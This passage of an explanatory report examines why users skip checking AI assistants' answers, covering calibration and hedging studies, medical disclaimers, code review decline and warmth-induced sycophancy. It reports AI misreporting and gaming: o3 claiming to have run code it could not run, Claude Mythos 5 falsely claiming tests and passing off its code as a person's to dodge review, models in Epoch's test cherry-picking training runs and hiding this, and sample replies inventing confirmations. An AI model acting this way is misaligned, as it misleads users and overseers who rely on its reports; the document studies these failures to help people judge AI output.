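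People in the first-person group also reported searching the web themselves for 34.1% of the answers with a hedge, compared with 23.0% of those without one. But they did not click the links inside hedged answers significantly more often. They also said they were less willing to use the system than people who saw no hedges. A few participants in the two hedged groups took the hedges as encouragement to check, but another thought the system hedged "to absolve it of responsibility" for mistakes.

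### How well models put doubt into words

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that models of the time seldom expressed doubt unprompted, even when they were wrong. When the researchers asked models to express their confidence, on average 47% of the confident answers were wrong.

Newer models vary widely in how closely their confidence matches their accuracy. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the average gap between the two was about 7 percentage points for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and a human tester did better than any of the models. The gap was about 9 points for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro but 34 for the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A user who has learned how far to trust one model when it states 90% confidence therefore can't assume that a smaller model in the same family is as reliable when it states the same figure.

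Stated confidence also does little to help users choose which answers to check if it is nearly always high. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. On questions where the evidence was buried, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rated 118 of its 123 answers at 90 or above. Those 118 answers had an average rating of 98, but only 81% were right. A user who checked only the answers rated below 90 would have checked five, found four errors and missed 22. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the clean questions and mildly overconfident on the buried ones.

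The ratings can be more useful when they vary. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra pick unsolved geometry conjectures it thought it could settle, estimate its chance of success on each, and then attempt 87 of them. When a success and a failure are picked at random, the success has the higher estimate about 71% of the time.

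A model might use a hedge such as "perhaps" to express a different level of confidence than its readers assume. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) therefore tested only whether each model used a phrase consistently. Liu and Cohan told 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to hedge when uncertain. They then averaged each model's internal confidence across the sentences containing a given phrase.

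The models' average internal confidence was similar across phrases and shifted with the kind of question. For GPT-5, a phrase's average differed from the model's internal confidence in a given sentence by 11 points on similar questions and by 26 on a different set. Models ranked phrases in a fairly stable order, but for most models this stability came partly from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When unhedged sentences were excluded, the correlation between Gemini 2.5 Flash's rankings on different sets of questions fell from 0.86 to 0.39. With a model like that, a reader probably learns more from whether it hedges than from which hedge it uses.

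### Hedging every answer

Making assistants hedge every answer could reduce overconfidence, but it wouldn't show users which answers are more likely to be wrong. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give the example of a model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence in every answer. The model is perfectly calibrated, but the user can't tell which answers to check.

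Suppose a user asks 100 questions with the same stakes as the permit question, and two of the answers are wrong. A warning on all 100 is true, but with a 2% chance of error, a check is worth only $3.20, less than the $5 it costs. The user therefore ignores the warnings and loses $400. If the warning instead appears on ten answers that include both errors, the user spends $50 on checks and loses another $80 on average to errors that the checks miss. Even if one of the two errors carries no warning, the average total is $290.

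Randomly placed hedges made people more accurate in Kim's experiment, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the objection. The AI was wrong half the time, so almost anything that made people more sceptical was likely to help. In an exploratory comparison within the group shown impersonal hedges, a hedge raised accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0% when the AI was wrong, but lowered it from 94.8% to 83.1% when the AI was right. If those effects held at other error rates, a random impersonal hedge would help only when the AI was wrong more than about 43% of the time. The same calculation gives roughly 30% for first-person hedges, although when the AI was right, the group shown those hedges did no worse overall than people who saw no hedges.

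These thresholds are rough, but current assistants' error rates on most questions people ask are probably well below them. Participants also saw only eight questions, too few to show whether people learn to ignore constant hedges.

The objection therefore holds against uniform hedging, but not against hedges that vary with the model's confidence in each answer. Yona and colleagues propose such hedges as a goal, and developers can train for something close to this by rewarding calibration. The remedy is still limited. In the research Yona and colleagues review, confidence signals generally rank a right answer above a wrong one 70% to 85% of the time on realistic factual questions. Hedges based on internal confidence also will not flag errors the model is confident about.

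### Medical disclaimers and referrals

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, found that medical disclaimers, a standard caveat, had almost disappeared from language models' answers. They put 500 common patient questions, three times each, to models released from 2022 to 2025. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 to 0.97% for 2025. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, while the 2025 figure is an average of four models, two of which gave no disclaimers.

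The November 2026 audit by Flathers and colleagues found a not-qualified disclaimer in 11% of replies, which is the figure to compare with the 0.97% from Sharma and colleagues. The audit separately found that 85% of replies advised seeing a professional, but this figure is not comparable because Sharma and colleagues counted only statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. They deliberately left out phrases such as "consult your physician" because these do not mention the model's own limitations.

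Even that comparison is rough, because the audit covered only mental health, where disclaimers had been unusually common. In the 2025 study, GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of its answers about mental health and 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions. In the audit, a model with the same name included one in only 4% to 24% of its replies, depending on who seemed to be asking. The results evidently depend heavily on which questions are asked and how disclaimers are counted, so the higher figure in 2026 is not evidence that disclaimers have returned. The 11% figure also combines very different rates. Disclaimers appeared in fewer than 2% of replies from 21 of the 41 models, but in 91% of those from Qwen 3.5 Plus.

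A disclaimer that the assistant isn't qualified gives users nothing specific to check, and neither does a standing notice that it can make mistakes. A referral to a doctor does give them a way to check, and the doctor may have a good chance of finding an error, but an appointment takes far more effort than opening a web page. Replies to patients and caregivers included a referral 95% of the time, so a referral, like a hedge on every answer, does little to help users tell whether a particular piece of advice is doubtful.

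Neither study measured what users did, so the drop in disclaimers may have changed behaviour less than its size suggests. Some of the drop may be justified, since the more accurate models in Sharma and colleagues' tests on medical images included fewer disclaimers. But a more accurate model can still be wrong often enough to need a warning.

More specific caveats were common in the 2026 audit. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, came up in 541 replies about generalised anxiety. All but two warned about dependence, gave a time limit for taking the drugs or said they were not a first choice. A patient who reads such a warning knows what to ask the doctor about.

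## Polished work and false reports of checking

Assistants increasingly deliver finished work as well as answers. Instead of asking when applications close, the permit user might ask an assistant to fill in the whole application. The assistant returns a neat four-page form that looks complete, with the message "I checked every field against the city's requirements". Either the form's appearance or the message could stop the user from reading the requirements, even if the assistant never looked them up and a document is missing.

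### Work that looks finished

The *AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026) looked at how people treat such work, using 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January. An AI model recorded whether users did each of 11 things, such as specifying a format or questioning Claude's reasoning. In 12.3% of the conversations, Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, code or an interactive tool. The table compares these conversations with the rest.

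| What the user did | Difference in conversations with artifacts (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Gave examples | +13.4 |
| Refined the work over several exchanges | +9.7 |
| Identified missing context | −5.2 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Questioned Claude's reasoning | −3.1 |

In conversations with artifacts, users gave Claude more direction about what to make but questioned the result somewhat less. One would expect more scrutiny, because these conversations also had more refinement over several exchanges. Across the whole sample, users who refined the work this way were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as those who did not, and four times as likely to point out missing context. Perhaps users working on artifacts were mostly refining the layout and features and paid less attention to the content.

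Anthropic suggests that people may treat work as finished because it looks finished. With human work this is often reasonable, since someone who takes care over a report's layout has probably spent time on its content too. An assistant can produce the same layout in seconds whether or not the content is right, so the layout is much weaker evidence of quality.

The drop was largest for missing context. This fits the earlier evidence that omissions are hard to notice, as with the missing step in Colombatto and colleagues' event plans.

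A document can also lose the caveats that came with it. The assistant might mention in the chat that it guessed the floor area of the user's shop, but the form shows only the number, and the clerk who receives the form never sees the chat.

Anthropic also offers two explanations in which polish has no effect. Artifacts may involve tasks where facts matter less, such as designing a web page. Users may also check the work outside the chat by running the code, testing the app or showing a draft to a colleague. The index would miss these checks because it measures only the scrutiny users show in the chat.

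Users seem especially likely to check code outside the chat, because running a program is often quicker and more informative than asking Claude about it. But a loan calculator can run smoothly and still use the wrong interest formula. Documents can't be test-run, so if scrutiny fell just as much for them as for code, testing outside the chat would explain less of the drop.

Work from the newest models still needs checking. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees.

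### Saying that the check is already done

A confident tone makes an error seem less likely. An assistant's claim to have checked its answer can do the same, and it also makes checking again seem pointless.

Suppose the assistant tells the permit user, "I checked the date on the city's website." The user initially put the chance of a wrong date at 10% and knows that the website would reveal a wrong date 80% of the time. If the report is true, the assistant has already corrected any error the website would reveal. That leaves a 2% chance that the date is wrong, and the user would find nothing by looking at the same page again.

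The table shows what a $5 look at the website seems to be worth, first with the original $200 at stake and then with $20,000.

| What the user hears | Believed chance of error | Believed chance that the website reveals it | Value of looking with $200 at stake | Value of looking with $20,000 at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reassurance | 10% | 80% | $16 | $1,600 |
| A confident tone | 2% | 80% | $3.20 | $320 |
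| "I checked the city's website" | 2% | 0% | $0 | $0 |

When $20,000 is at stake, the user looks at the website despite the assistant's confident tone. A user who believes the assistant's report that it already checked the website has no reason to look, however high the stakes. If the report is false, skipping the check costs this user $1,595 on average. The user might still think it worthwhile to phone the permit office, because that is a different check, but phoning takes more effort.

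Users can allow for the possibility that a report is false. With $200 at stake, checking the answer themselves is worthwhile if they think more than about 31% of such reports are false. With $20,000 at stake, the threshold is about 0.3%. These figures come from the model of checking, not an experiment, and real users may give such reports more or less weight than in the model.

Accurate reports of checking save people from repeating work. But an assistant can write "all tests pass" whether or not it ran any tests. A log showing which tests ran and what they returned gives the user something to inspect.

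### False reports from coding agents

In April 2025, the nonprofit research lab Transluce described an early example. It tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model that had no tool for running code. The model often claimed to have run code, and often defended these claims when users questioned them. In one conversation, it said it had used a laptop outside ChatGPT.

A user who knew that o3 had no way to run code could see that the claim was false. Current coding agents can run tests, and usually do, so a false report from one of them is more believable.

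Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, gives several examples of the model's shortcomings compared with human researchers. Claude said it had tested some work from end to end when it had not. It reported that a new software release was healthy without checking this sufficiently, and it concluded from a test it never ran that it had found a security problem. In another case, it tried to pass off its own code as a person's to avoid a second review.

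*Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a commentary on the system card, describes the model skipping even checks that would have taken almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts. The commentary lists these among the failures that Anthropic documented in the model's day-to-day use inside the company. Anthropic identified six recurring patterns across 886 sessions of that use.

These examples don't show how common the behaviour is. Anthropic also tests how honestly its models summarise their coding work. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), another analysis of the system card, 4.6% of the new model's summaries were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. These rates aren't limited to false claims about testing, since a summary can also be dishonest in other ways, such as leaving out a known fault. They may also differ from rates in everyday use.

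Still, a change of this size would matter to users. If 65.2% of an agent's reports of checking were false, a $5 check in the permit example would be worth making whenever more than about $96 was at stake. At 4.6%, the threshold would be about $1,360, so the user could reasonably skip many more checks. However, a user who has seen 20 true reports in a row may stop checking even when the stakes are high, as with other systems that are usually reliable.

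Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, says that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it has completed a task. But the model is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. When a system prompt (standing instructions from whoever deploys the model) instructs it to assert something it knows is false, it complies more often if it judges the harm to be low. A business could conceivably use such instructions to have the model tell customers that it had verified every answer.

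These results come from a developer testing its own models, and other companies' agents may behave differently. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method for training models to report their own shortcuts.

### Research write-ups that overstate results

Users can often rerun an agent's software tests with little work, but repeating a research experiment may take as much work as doing it the first time. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a better method for training AI models. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time. Epoch compared their methods with one from a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen.

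Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after adjustment for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Yet both models' write-ups implied success.

Both had inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and reporting the best one. Scores vary by chance from one run to the next, so the best of several runs makes the method look better than it is. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true average. A reader who doesn't know about the other nine runs could easily mistake that difference for an improvement.

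Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model being trained). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the measures, and Sol's write-up left them out. Both write-ups also described their methods in detail as if they were new and effective, and barely mentioned the earlier work behind them.

Owen and Bye note that these descriptions of the methods weren't directly untrue. The models had done real experiments, unlike a coding agent that falsely claims to have run a test, so checking each sentence for errors would reveal little. The missing information was in transcripts of the models' reasoning, which the researchers could read. A reader with only the write-up might have to repeat the experiments, which had used thousands of dollars of computing time.

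Owen and Bye do not settle how much of this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. Newer models also left things out. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did not say that it had built on existing work, though it had probably seen the human researchers' paper in training and scored higher by partly reimplementing their method. This was a single research task, so it can't show how often write-ups are misleading, but Epoch's staff had to check every result themselves.

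### Twice as much code and less human review

If assistants' work often looks better than it is, more of its faults should surface later, particularly when people review less of it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The researchers followed 802 developers and their pull requests (PRs), which are proposed changes to a program's code. By April 2026, the company attributed about 90% of new PRs to AI.

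| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| PRs per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| PRs that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| PRs that a person reviewed with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| PRs that received an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

Output per developer doubled and human review became less common, but the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It also suggests that the human reviews the company dropped had prevented few of the faults that lead to reversals, or that automated review caught those faults instead.

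The result does not show that human review was unnecessary. Developers reverse a change only if they notice a fault and decide that undoing the change is the best response. Suppose 2% of changes have a serious fault, and developers notice and reverse half of those, which is 1% of all changes. If 4% had a serious fault but developers noticed and reversed only a quarter of those, they would still reverse 1% of all changes.

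He and colleagues acknowledge that counting reversals misses many defects, as well as code that will be hard to maintain. They also estimate that bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold with AI use, compared with 1.8-fold for all PRs. The data can't distinguish extra fixes for old faults from extra fixes for new ones. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to propose a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature, but this is only a rough test of whether the change caused problems.

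A study by He and colleagues compared pull requests at the company by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. After the company set its target, AI-written pull requests were no less likely to receive a human review. They also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to acceptance. This is evidence against the idea that reviewers trusted AI-written code because it looked polished, although developers may have used AI for more complex changes that needed more discussion.

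Overload better explains the decline in review. The number of PRs rose 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, but approved roughly twice as many PRs without comment as before. If the review percentages cover the same period as the rise in volume, the number of PRs with a written human comment grew by about two-thirds, while the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

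*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds a similar decline in review in code from 224 organisations, including prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the rate for pull requests with AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower. Unlike the figures from He and colleagues, this comparison may partly reflect differences in who wrote the changes and how large they were.

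By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level on pull requests with traces of AI, and to 46% on those without. Some of the latter may contain AI-written code that the researchers couldn't detect. But comments fell nearly as much in that group, so reviewers' trust in AI-written code is unlikely to be the main reason for the decline.

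## Warmth, praise and emotional pressure

Warmth and praise from an assistant can also discourage checking. If the permit user mentions being worried about the deadline, the assistant might reply, "You've been so organised about this! Applications close Friday, and I'm with you all the way." The encouragement adds no evidence for the date, but a user who feels supported may be less inclined to question it.

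Friendly language could have this effect in several ways, and one reply can combine them.

| What the assistant does | What it might tell the permit user | Why the user might not check |
|---|---|---|
| Sounds warm | "Good news, you have until Friday!" | The date is easier to accept |
| Praises the user's judgement | "You clearly know how permits work" | Someone with good judgement seems not to need a check |
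| Suggests a relationship | "After all we've been through, you can count on me" | Doubting the date feels like an insult |
| Discourages outside opinions | "Your brother will only confuse you" | The user doesn't ask someone who might know the date |

In the model of checking, warmth and praise lower p, how likely the user thinks an error is. Feeling a relationship with the assistant raises c, which includes embarrassment. Discouraging outside opinions lowers q, how likely the user thinks it is that asking someone would reveal a mistake. The best evidence is about warmth, often combined with praise.

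### A warm chatbot alongside web search

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot to help. Each participant saw three right answers and three wrong ones from the chatbot, randomly assigned to the questions. For example, when the question was which South American country has the greatest plant biodiversity after Brazil, the chatbot answered either Colombia, which is right, or Venezuela.

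Half of the experiment's design concerned the chatbot's tone. Some participants used a neutral chatbot, and others used a warm one that gave the same answers in friendlier words. Every warm answer began "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional language, and ended with a cheerful offer to explore the topic further. Participants could message the chatbot, click a button to open a Google search, or use any other source. A browser extension logged the pages they visited.

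People followed wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm. Their odds of doing so were roughly twice as high (coefficient 0.72, p = .030), so a typical participant would follow a wrong answer about 53% of the time instead of 35%. The estimate is imprecise, and its standard error gives a 95% range from 8% higher odds to almost four times the odds.

Yazan and colleagues emphasise that the effect was significant only for wrong answers, but the coefficient for right answers was nearly the same (0.66, p = .057). The two results fall on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold, which is poor evidence that warmth affects wrong answers in particular. If the effect is real, it is more likely that warmth made people readier to agree with whatever the chatbot told them.

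Warmth had a statistically significant effect in only one of the eight main analyses, and it did not significantly reduce participants' accuracy, even when the chatbot was wrong. Agreement could increase without accuracy falling because each question had four options. Someone who rejected Venezuela might have picked another wrong country, so some of the extra agreement may have come from people who would have been wrong anyway.

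Participants also rated the neutral chatbot as fairly warm (4.78, against 5.66 for the warm one), so a colder neutral chatbot might have produced a larger difference. Because every warm answer opened by praising the question, the experiment can't separate the effect of praise from that of warmth.

### Why counting checks can miss the effect

Warmth did not measurably change whether participants sent the chatbot a message, opened another AI source or opened an ordinary web page. Personal habit mattered far more. 82 participants consulted non-AI sources on all six questions, 63 on none, and the other 54 on only some.

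Because so many people follow a fixed habit, a chatbot's tone can do little to change the number of checks. The large differences between people also make any effect hard to detect. For non-AI sources, the 95% range runs from about a tenth to three times the odds of checking, so the experiment doesn't rule out a large effect in either direction.

Counting checks also doesn't measure what people do with the results. Suppose the permit user finds a different date on the city's website but still goes with the friendly assistant's answer. A log would record a check, just as it would for a user who corrected the date.

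In the original permit example, checking the website revealed 80% of wrong dates and brought the user's expected loss down to $9. If a warm tone leads the user to believe the assistant in three out of eight cases where the website contradicts it, checking corrects only 50% of wrong dates. The expected loss rises to $15, including the $5 check, even though the user checks just as often.

Yazan and colleagues explain their result similarly, suggesting that when sources conflicted, warmth nudged participants towards the chatbot's answer without their noticing. This is plausible, but the extension recorded only which pages people visited, so the researchers could not tell whether a given participant had seen conflicting evidence.

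Many of the checks may have been misleading too. For each question, the researchers chose the chatbot's wrong answer from the most common misleading answers in search results, so participants who searched the web could have found pages that seemed to confirm the error, as happened to some of the dermatologists who read an AI's sources. Visiting more non-AI pages did not predict higher accuracy. People who tended to consult other AI sources were more accurate, although they may have differed in other ways.

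Participants were also no more likely to open a non-AI source when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. They did so more often when they thought a question was difficult for a chatbot, but this belief was unreliable. People who held it were better at rejecting wrong answers but worse at accepting right ones.

People with more general trust in chatbots were much less likely to open a non-AI source. Participants rated their trust after the task, so their experience in the experiment may have influenced their ratings. Pyae's survey found no link between trust and checking, possibly because it relied on people's own reports, whereas the browser extension recorded what participants did. Yazan and colleagues asked participants how they had decided what to believe and classed only 33 as always checking, although 82 had opened a non-AI source for every question.

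Asking users about an assistant's tone may be no more reliable. Only seven participants mentioned warmth in their explanations. Three said it made them trust the chatbot, but four saw it as a drawback, including one who called the chatbot "frequently incorrect despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor".

The sample may be unusual because most people who started the survey left when they learned they had to install the extension. Those who stayed might be more relaxed about technology or more diligent than the average user.

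### Conversational delivery and a button to verify

Both an assistant's words and the way it delivers them can make it seem human. Liao and Sundar tested this in *Chat but Verify* with 477 American adults, who believed they were trying out a new health assistant. Its replies included false claims, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Liao called some of the claims "ridiculous" (quoted in McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

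The experiment used two versions of the assistant, one more conversational than the other. According to a Russian newspaper report, Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), the more conversational version greeted participants, made small talk, remembered details from earlier in the chat and displayed its replies letter by letter, as if it were typing. The researchers had scripted the dialogue, which let them control the information that participants saw.

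Participants trusted the assistant more when it was more conversational. Liao and Sundar attribute this to a weakening of the "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements or detect emotions. According to Век, the conversational style made the assistant seem less robotic but no more accurate or objective, and seeming less robotic was enough to raise trust.

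This explanation is less certain than the effect. In an earlier conference abstract about the experiment, Liao and Sundar instead attributed the effect to social presence, the feeling of being with another person. Both explanations could be true, but the remedies differ. If social presence is responsible, removing the greetings and small talk might help, whereas reminding users that the assistant is a machine would address the other cause more directly.

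The researchers also varied how participants could verify the claims. One group had no way to do so, one saw only a cue, one had to click a button to verify before continuing, and one could choose whether to click it. McVerry describes the cue as a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, while Век describes it as a verification button that did not work. Both report that the cue made little or no difference to trust.

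Trust fell among the people who clicked to verify. The researchers assigned the groups at random, so the result for those who had to click is good evidence that verification itself lowered trust. Those who chose to click, however, may have been more sceptical from the start.

Of the 122 people who could choose whether to verify the information, 61 did. Verifying took a single click, so half is a low rate for health claims this implausible. But participants thought they were testing a product, and most had no reason to act on the advice, so they had little to lose by accepting an error. A patient deciding about cancer treatment might behave differently.

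The main result for conversational style concerns trust, not checking. Evidence that the style deters checking would be fewer clicks from participants who saw the more conversational version and could choose whether to click. The experiment also can't show whether checking would have left participants' trust in correct information intact, because every claim they could verify was wrong.

### Training a model to be warm

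Yazan and Liao's experiments kept the chatbot's claims the same and changed only the delivery. In practice, making an assistant warmer can also change its answers. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) studied this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* by training five models to write more warmly. The models were GPT-4o and four smaller open models, all five well behind today's best.

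The researchers started with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. They had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in a warmer style while keeping the facts the same, then trained each model on the rewritten versions. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), they told GPT-4o to use reassurance, validation of the user's feelings, an inclusive "we", and prose written "as if speaking directly to a trusted friend".

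The warm models then made more mistakes than the originals on four sets of questions.

| Questions | Increase in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge (MedQA) | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories (Disinfo) | 5.4 |
| General facts (TriviaQA) | 4.9 |

The original models had error rates of 4% to 35%, and the average increase was 7.43 percentage points. The abstract of the version published in *Nature* in April 2026 puts the increase at 10 to 30 points, which is well above that average.

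The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when users expressed sadness along with their question, which is when they might most want a warm reply. The gap was 11 points when users stated a wrong belief, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France. It narrowed to 5.24 points when users expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it.

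The Oxford Internet Institute (2026), where the researchers work, gives an example in a summary. If a user asks whether coughing can prevent a heart attack, most models respond that this is a hoax. A warmer model might begin by calling coughing "an interesting response", which a frightened user could easily take as a yes.

Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether something other than warmth could explain the errors. They trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so retraining alone did not cause the errors. Warm replies were shorter on average, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.43 points to 6.99.

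Scores on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, except that the smallest model did worse on general knowledge, so a developer who relied on those tests could miss the loss of accuracy. Using standing instructions to make a model warm, without retraining it, sometimes had similar but smaller and less consistent effects.

Warmth could thus increase the need for checking while making it seem less necessary. Suppose warmth training raises the chance of a wrong permit date from 10% to 17.4%, while the warm tone lowers the user's estimate to 2%. A check is then worth about $28, but the user thinks it is worth $3.20. Skipping it costs the user about $23 on average, compared with $11 if the tone had misled the user without the date becoming less reliable.

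These sums combine an average from benchmark questions with an invented effect on the user, so they only illustrate how the two problems add up. Ibrahim and colleagues did not test how people responded to the wrong answers. They also note that companies may use more sophisticated training methods, and they do not claim that every method of making a model warm reduces its accuracy.

### Agreement, praise and embarrassment

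Yazan's warm chatbot praised questions, which doesn't indicate whether users are right. Praise for their judgement is more likely to make checking seem unnecessary, especially when the assistant also agrees with them.

Suppose the permit user is already 80% sure that the deadline is Friday and asks the assistant to confirm it. An assistant that judged the date independently might confirm a right date 90% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time. After hearing "You're right, well remembered!", the user could reasonably be 97% sure. Checking the city's website would then be worth $4.32, less than the $5 it costs.

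But if the assistant tends to agree and confirms half of all wrong dates, the chance of an error after it agrees is about 12%, and the same check is worth about $19.50. The user has mistaken a repetition of their own date for a second opinion. This is a serious problem for people who judge an answer by whether sources agree. Agreement between sources was the most common reason that Yazan and colleagues' participants gave for believing an answer.

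In this example, the compliment makes the confirmation more pleasant to hear, but the agreement causes most of the harm. An experiment on praise would need to vary only whether the assistant complimented the user, while keeping its answer and rate of agreement the same.

Feeling a relationship with an assistant probably affects whether users question it openly more than whether they check its answers privately. Someone asking about a permit who feels awkward saying "Are you sure?" to a friendly assistant can still open the city's website in another tab. If the check is worth $16 and takes $5 worth of time, embarrassment would prevent it only if it felt worse than losing $11.

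Some users may feel disloyal even when they check an assistant's answers in private. Researchers could record both the questions people ask the assistant and the pages they open to find out whether warmth reduces scrutiny, checking or both.

### Discouraging outside opinions

A user who never opens the city's website may still mention the permit to someone else. A brother who runs a shop might remember a different deadline, or notice that the user is applying for the wrong permit. Catching the wrong permit is particularly valuable, because the user would not have thought to look for that mistake.

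An assistant can keep a user from checking its answer with other people by saying that others won't understand or that asking them will only cause confusion. A user who believes this becomes less likely to ask anyone. This can work even if the assistant sounds no more certain of its answer.

Some indirect evidence suggests that second opinions influence how people judge advice. Tutella (2026), in *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors*, describes an experiment in which a chatbot played a doctor in an online therapy session with 135 adults, and an AI system then gave a second opinion. Participants found the doctor's assessment more credible when the AI system agreed with it, but saw more medical uncertainty and thought the doctor lazier when it disagreed. This is the reverse of an assistant steering users away from other people, but it illustrates how those users would lose disagreements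 that prompt doubt.

Warnings about outside sources are sometimes justified. An assistant might say, "That forum post is from 2023, and the permit office's page has the current date." This gives the user a reason they can examine and directs them to a better source. An assistant that says "You don't need anyone else's opinion" discourages the user from asking other people and doesn't offer another way to check.

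A complete transcript can show that an assistant discouraged a user from talking to others. Extracts in a court complaint are allegations, and the plaintiff chose them. Neither shows how common the behaviour is, or whether the user would otherwise have asked someone.

Longer sessions with companion chatbots are not evidence that users check less. Ibrahim and colleagues note that services such as Replika and Character.ai design their chatbots for friendship or romance. If such a chatbot pleads with a user not to leave, it is pressing them to keep chatting. The user can stay for an hour and look up every claim in another tab, or leave at once without checking anything. However, a chatbot that takes up a user's evenings may also leave them with fewer people to ask.

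### The case for warmth

A warm assistant might make some users more willing to check. Someone embarrassed about not understanding the permit form may find it easier to ask a friendly assistant "Which page says that?" than to ask a curt one. In the model, warmth would then lower c.

Yazan and colleagues found no sign that people sent the warm chatbot more messages, but their experiment was a weak test of this idea because few people feel embarrassed about not knowing which country has the most plant species. A better test would use questions that reveal something about the user, such as a debt, a symptom or a basic gap in their knowledge.

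Warmth may also reduce underreliance. For a typical participant in the same experiment, the coefficients imply that warmth raised agreement with right answers from about 75% to 85%, and with wrong answers from 35% to 53%. If accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, warmth would help overall when the chatbot was wrong less than about 37% of the time. If accepting a wrong answer is five times as bad, the threshold drops to about 10%.

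Both thresholds rest on imprecise estimates, and the estimate for right answers was not statistically significant. The thresholds also leave out any errors that warmth training adds. Even so, a warm tone could plausibly do more good than harm in an assistant that is nearly always right, provided its answers stay as accurate.

Users who find an assistant more credible don't necessarily check its answers less. *Unveiling the nature of generative AI customization*, a study of Google's Gemini, found that people who customised its replies considered it more credible. Customising also gave them a sense of control, which was associated with a stronger intention to check facts. The study examined customisation rather than warmth, and people don't always do what they intend, but it suggests that a pleasant experience can leave users feeling entitled to question the answer.

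Ibrahim and colleagues propose training models on examples of "warm but honest" disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, but say it is an open question whether this would preserve both warmth and honesty. For the permit user, such a reply might be, "I can see why the deadline is worrying you. I'm not certain it's Friday, so please look at the date at the top of this page before you plan your week."

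## How assistants respond when asked to double-check

Users who doubt an answer often ask the assistant about it first, because typing "Are you sure?" is easier than opening another page. The reply can lead to a real check or persuade the user that none is needed.

### Six replies to "Are you sure?"

Suppose the assistant has told the permit user that applications close on Friday, and the user asks, "Are you sure it's Friday?"

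| Kind of reply | What the assistant might say | What the user learns about the date |
|---|---|---|
| Reassurance with no new check | "Yes, it's definitely Friday." | Almost nothing |
| Invented confirmation | "I've just double-checked the city's website, and it's Friday." (It never opened the website.) | Nothing, though it sounds like proof |
| Irritation or blame | "I've already told you. Your calendar must be wrong." | Nothing, and asking again becomes harder |
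| Giving in without reason | "I'm sorry, you're right to question that. It's Monday." | Very little, because the assistant has no new evidence |
| Real recheck | "I've now opened the permit page, and it says Monday. I was wrong. Here is the link." | What the page says, and where to confirm it |
| Pointing to an independent source | "I can't open the page from here, but the date is at the top of it." | Where to find the answer |

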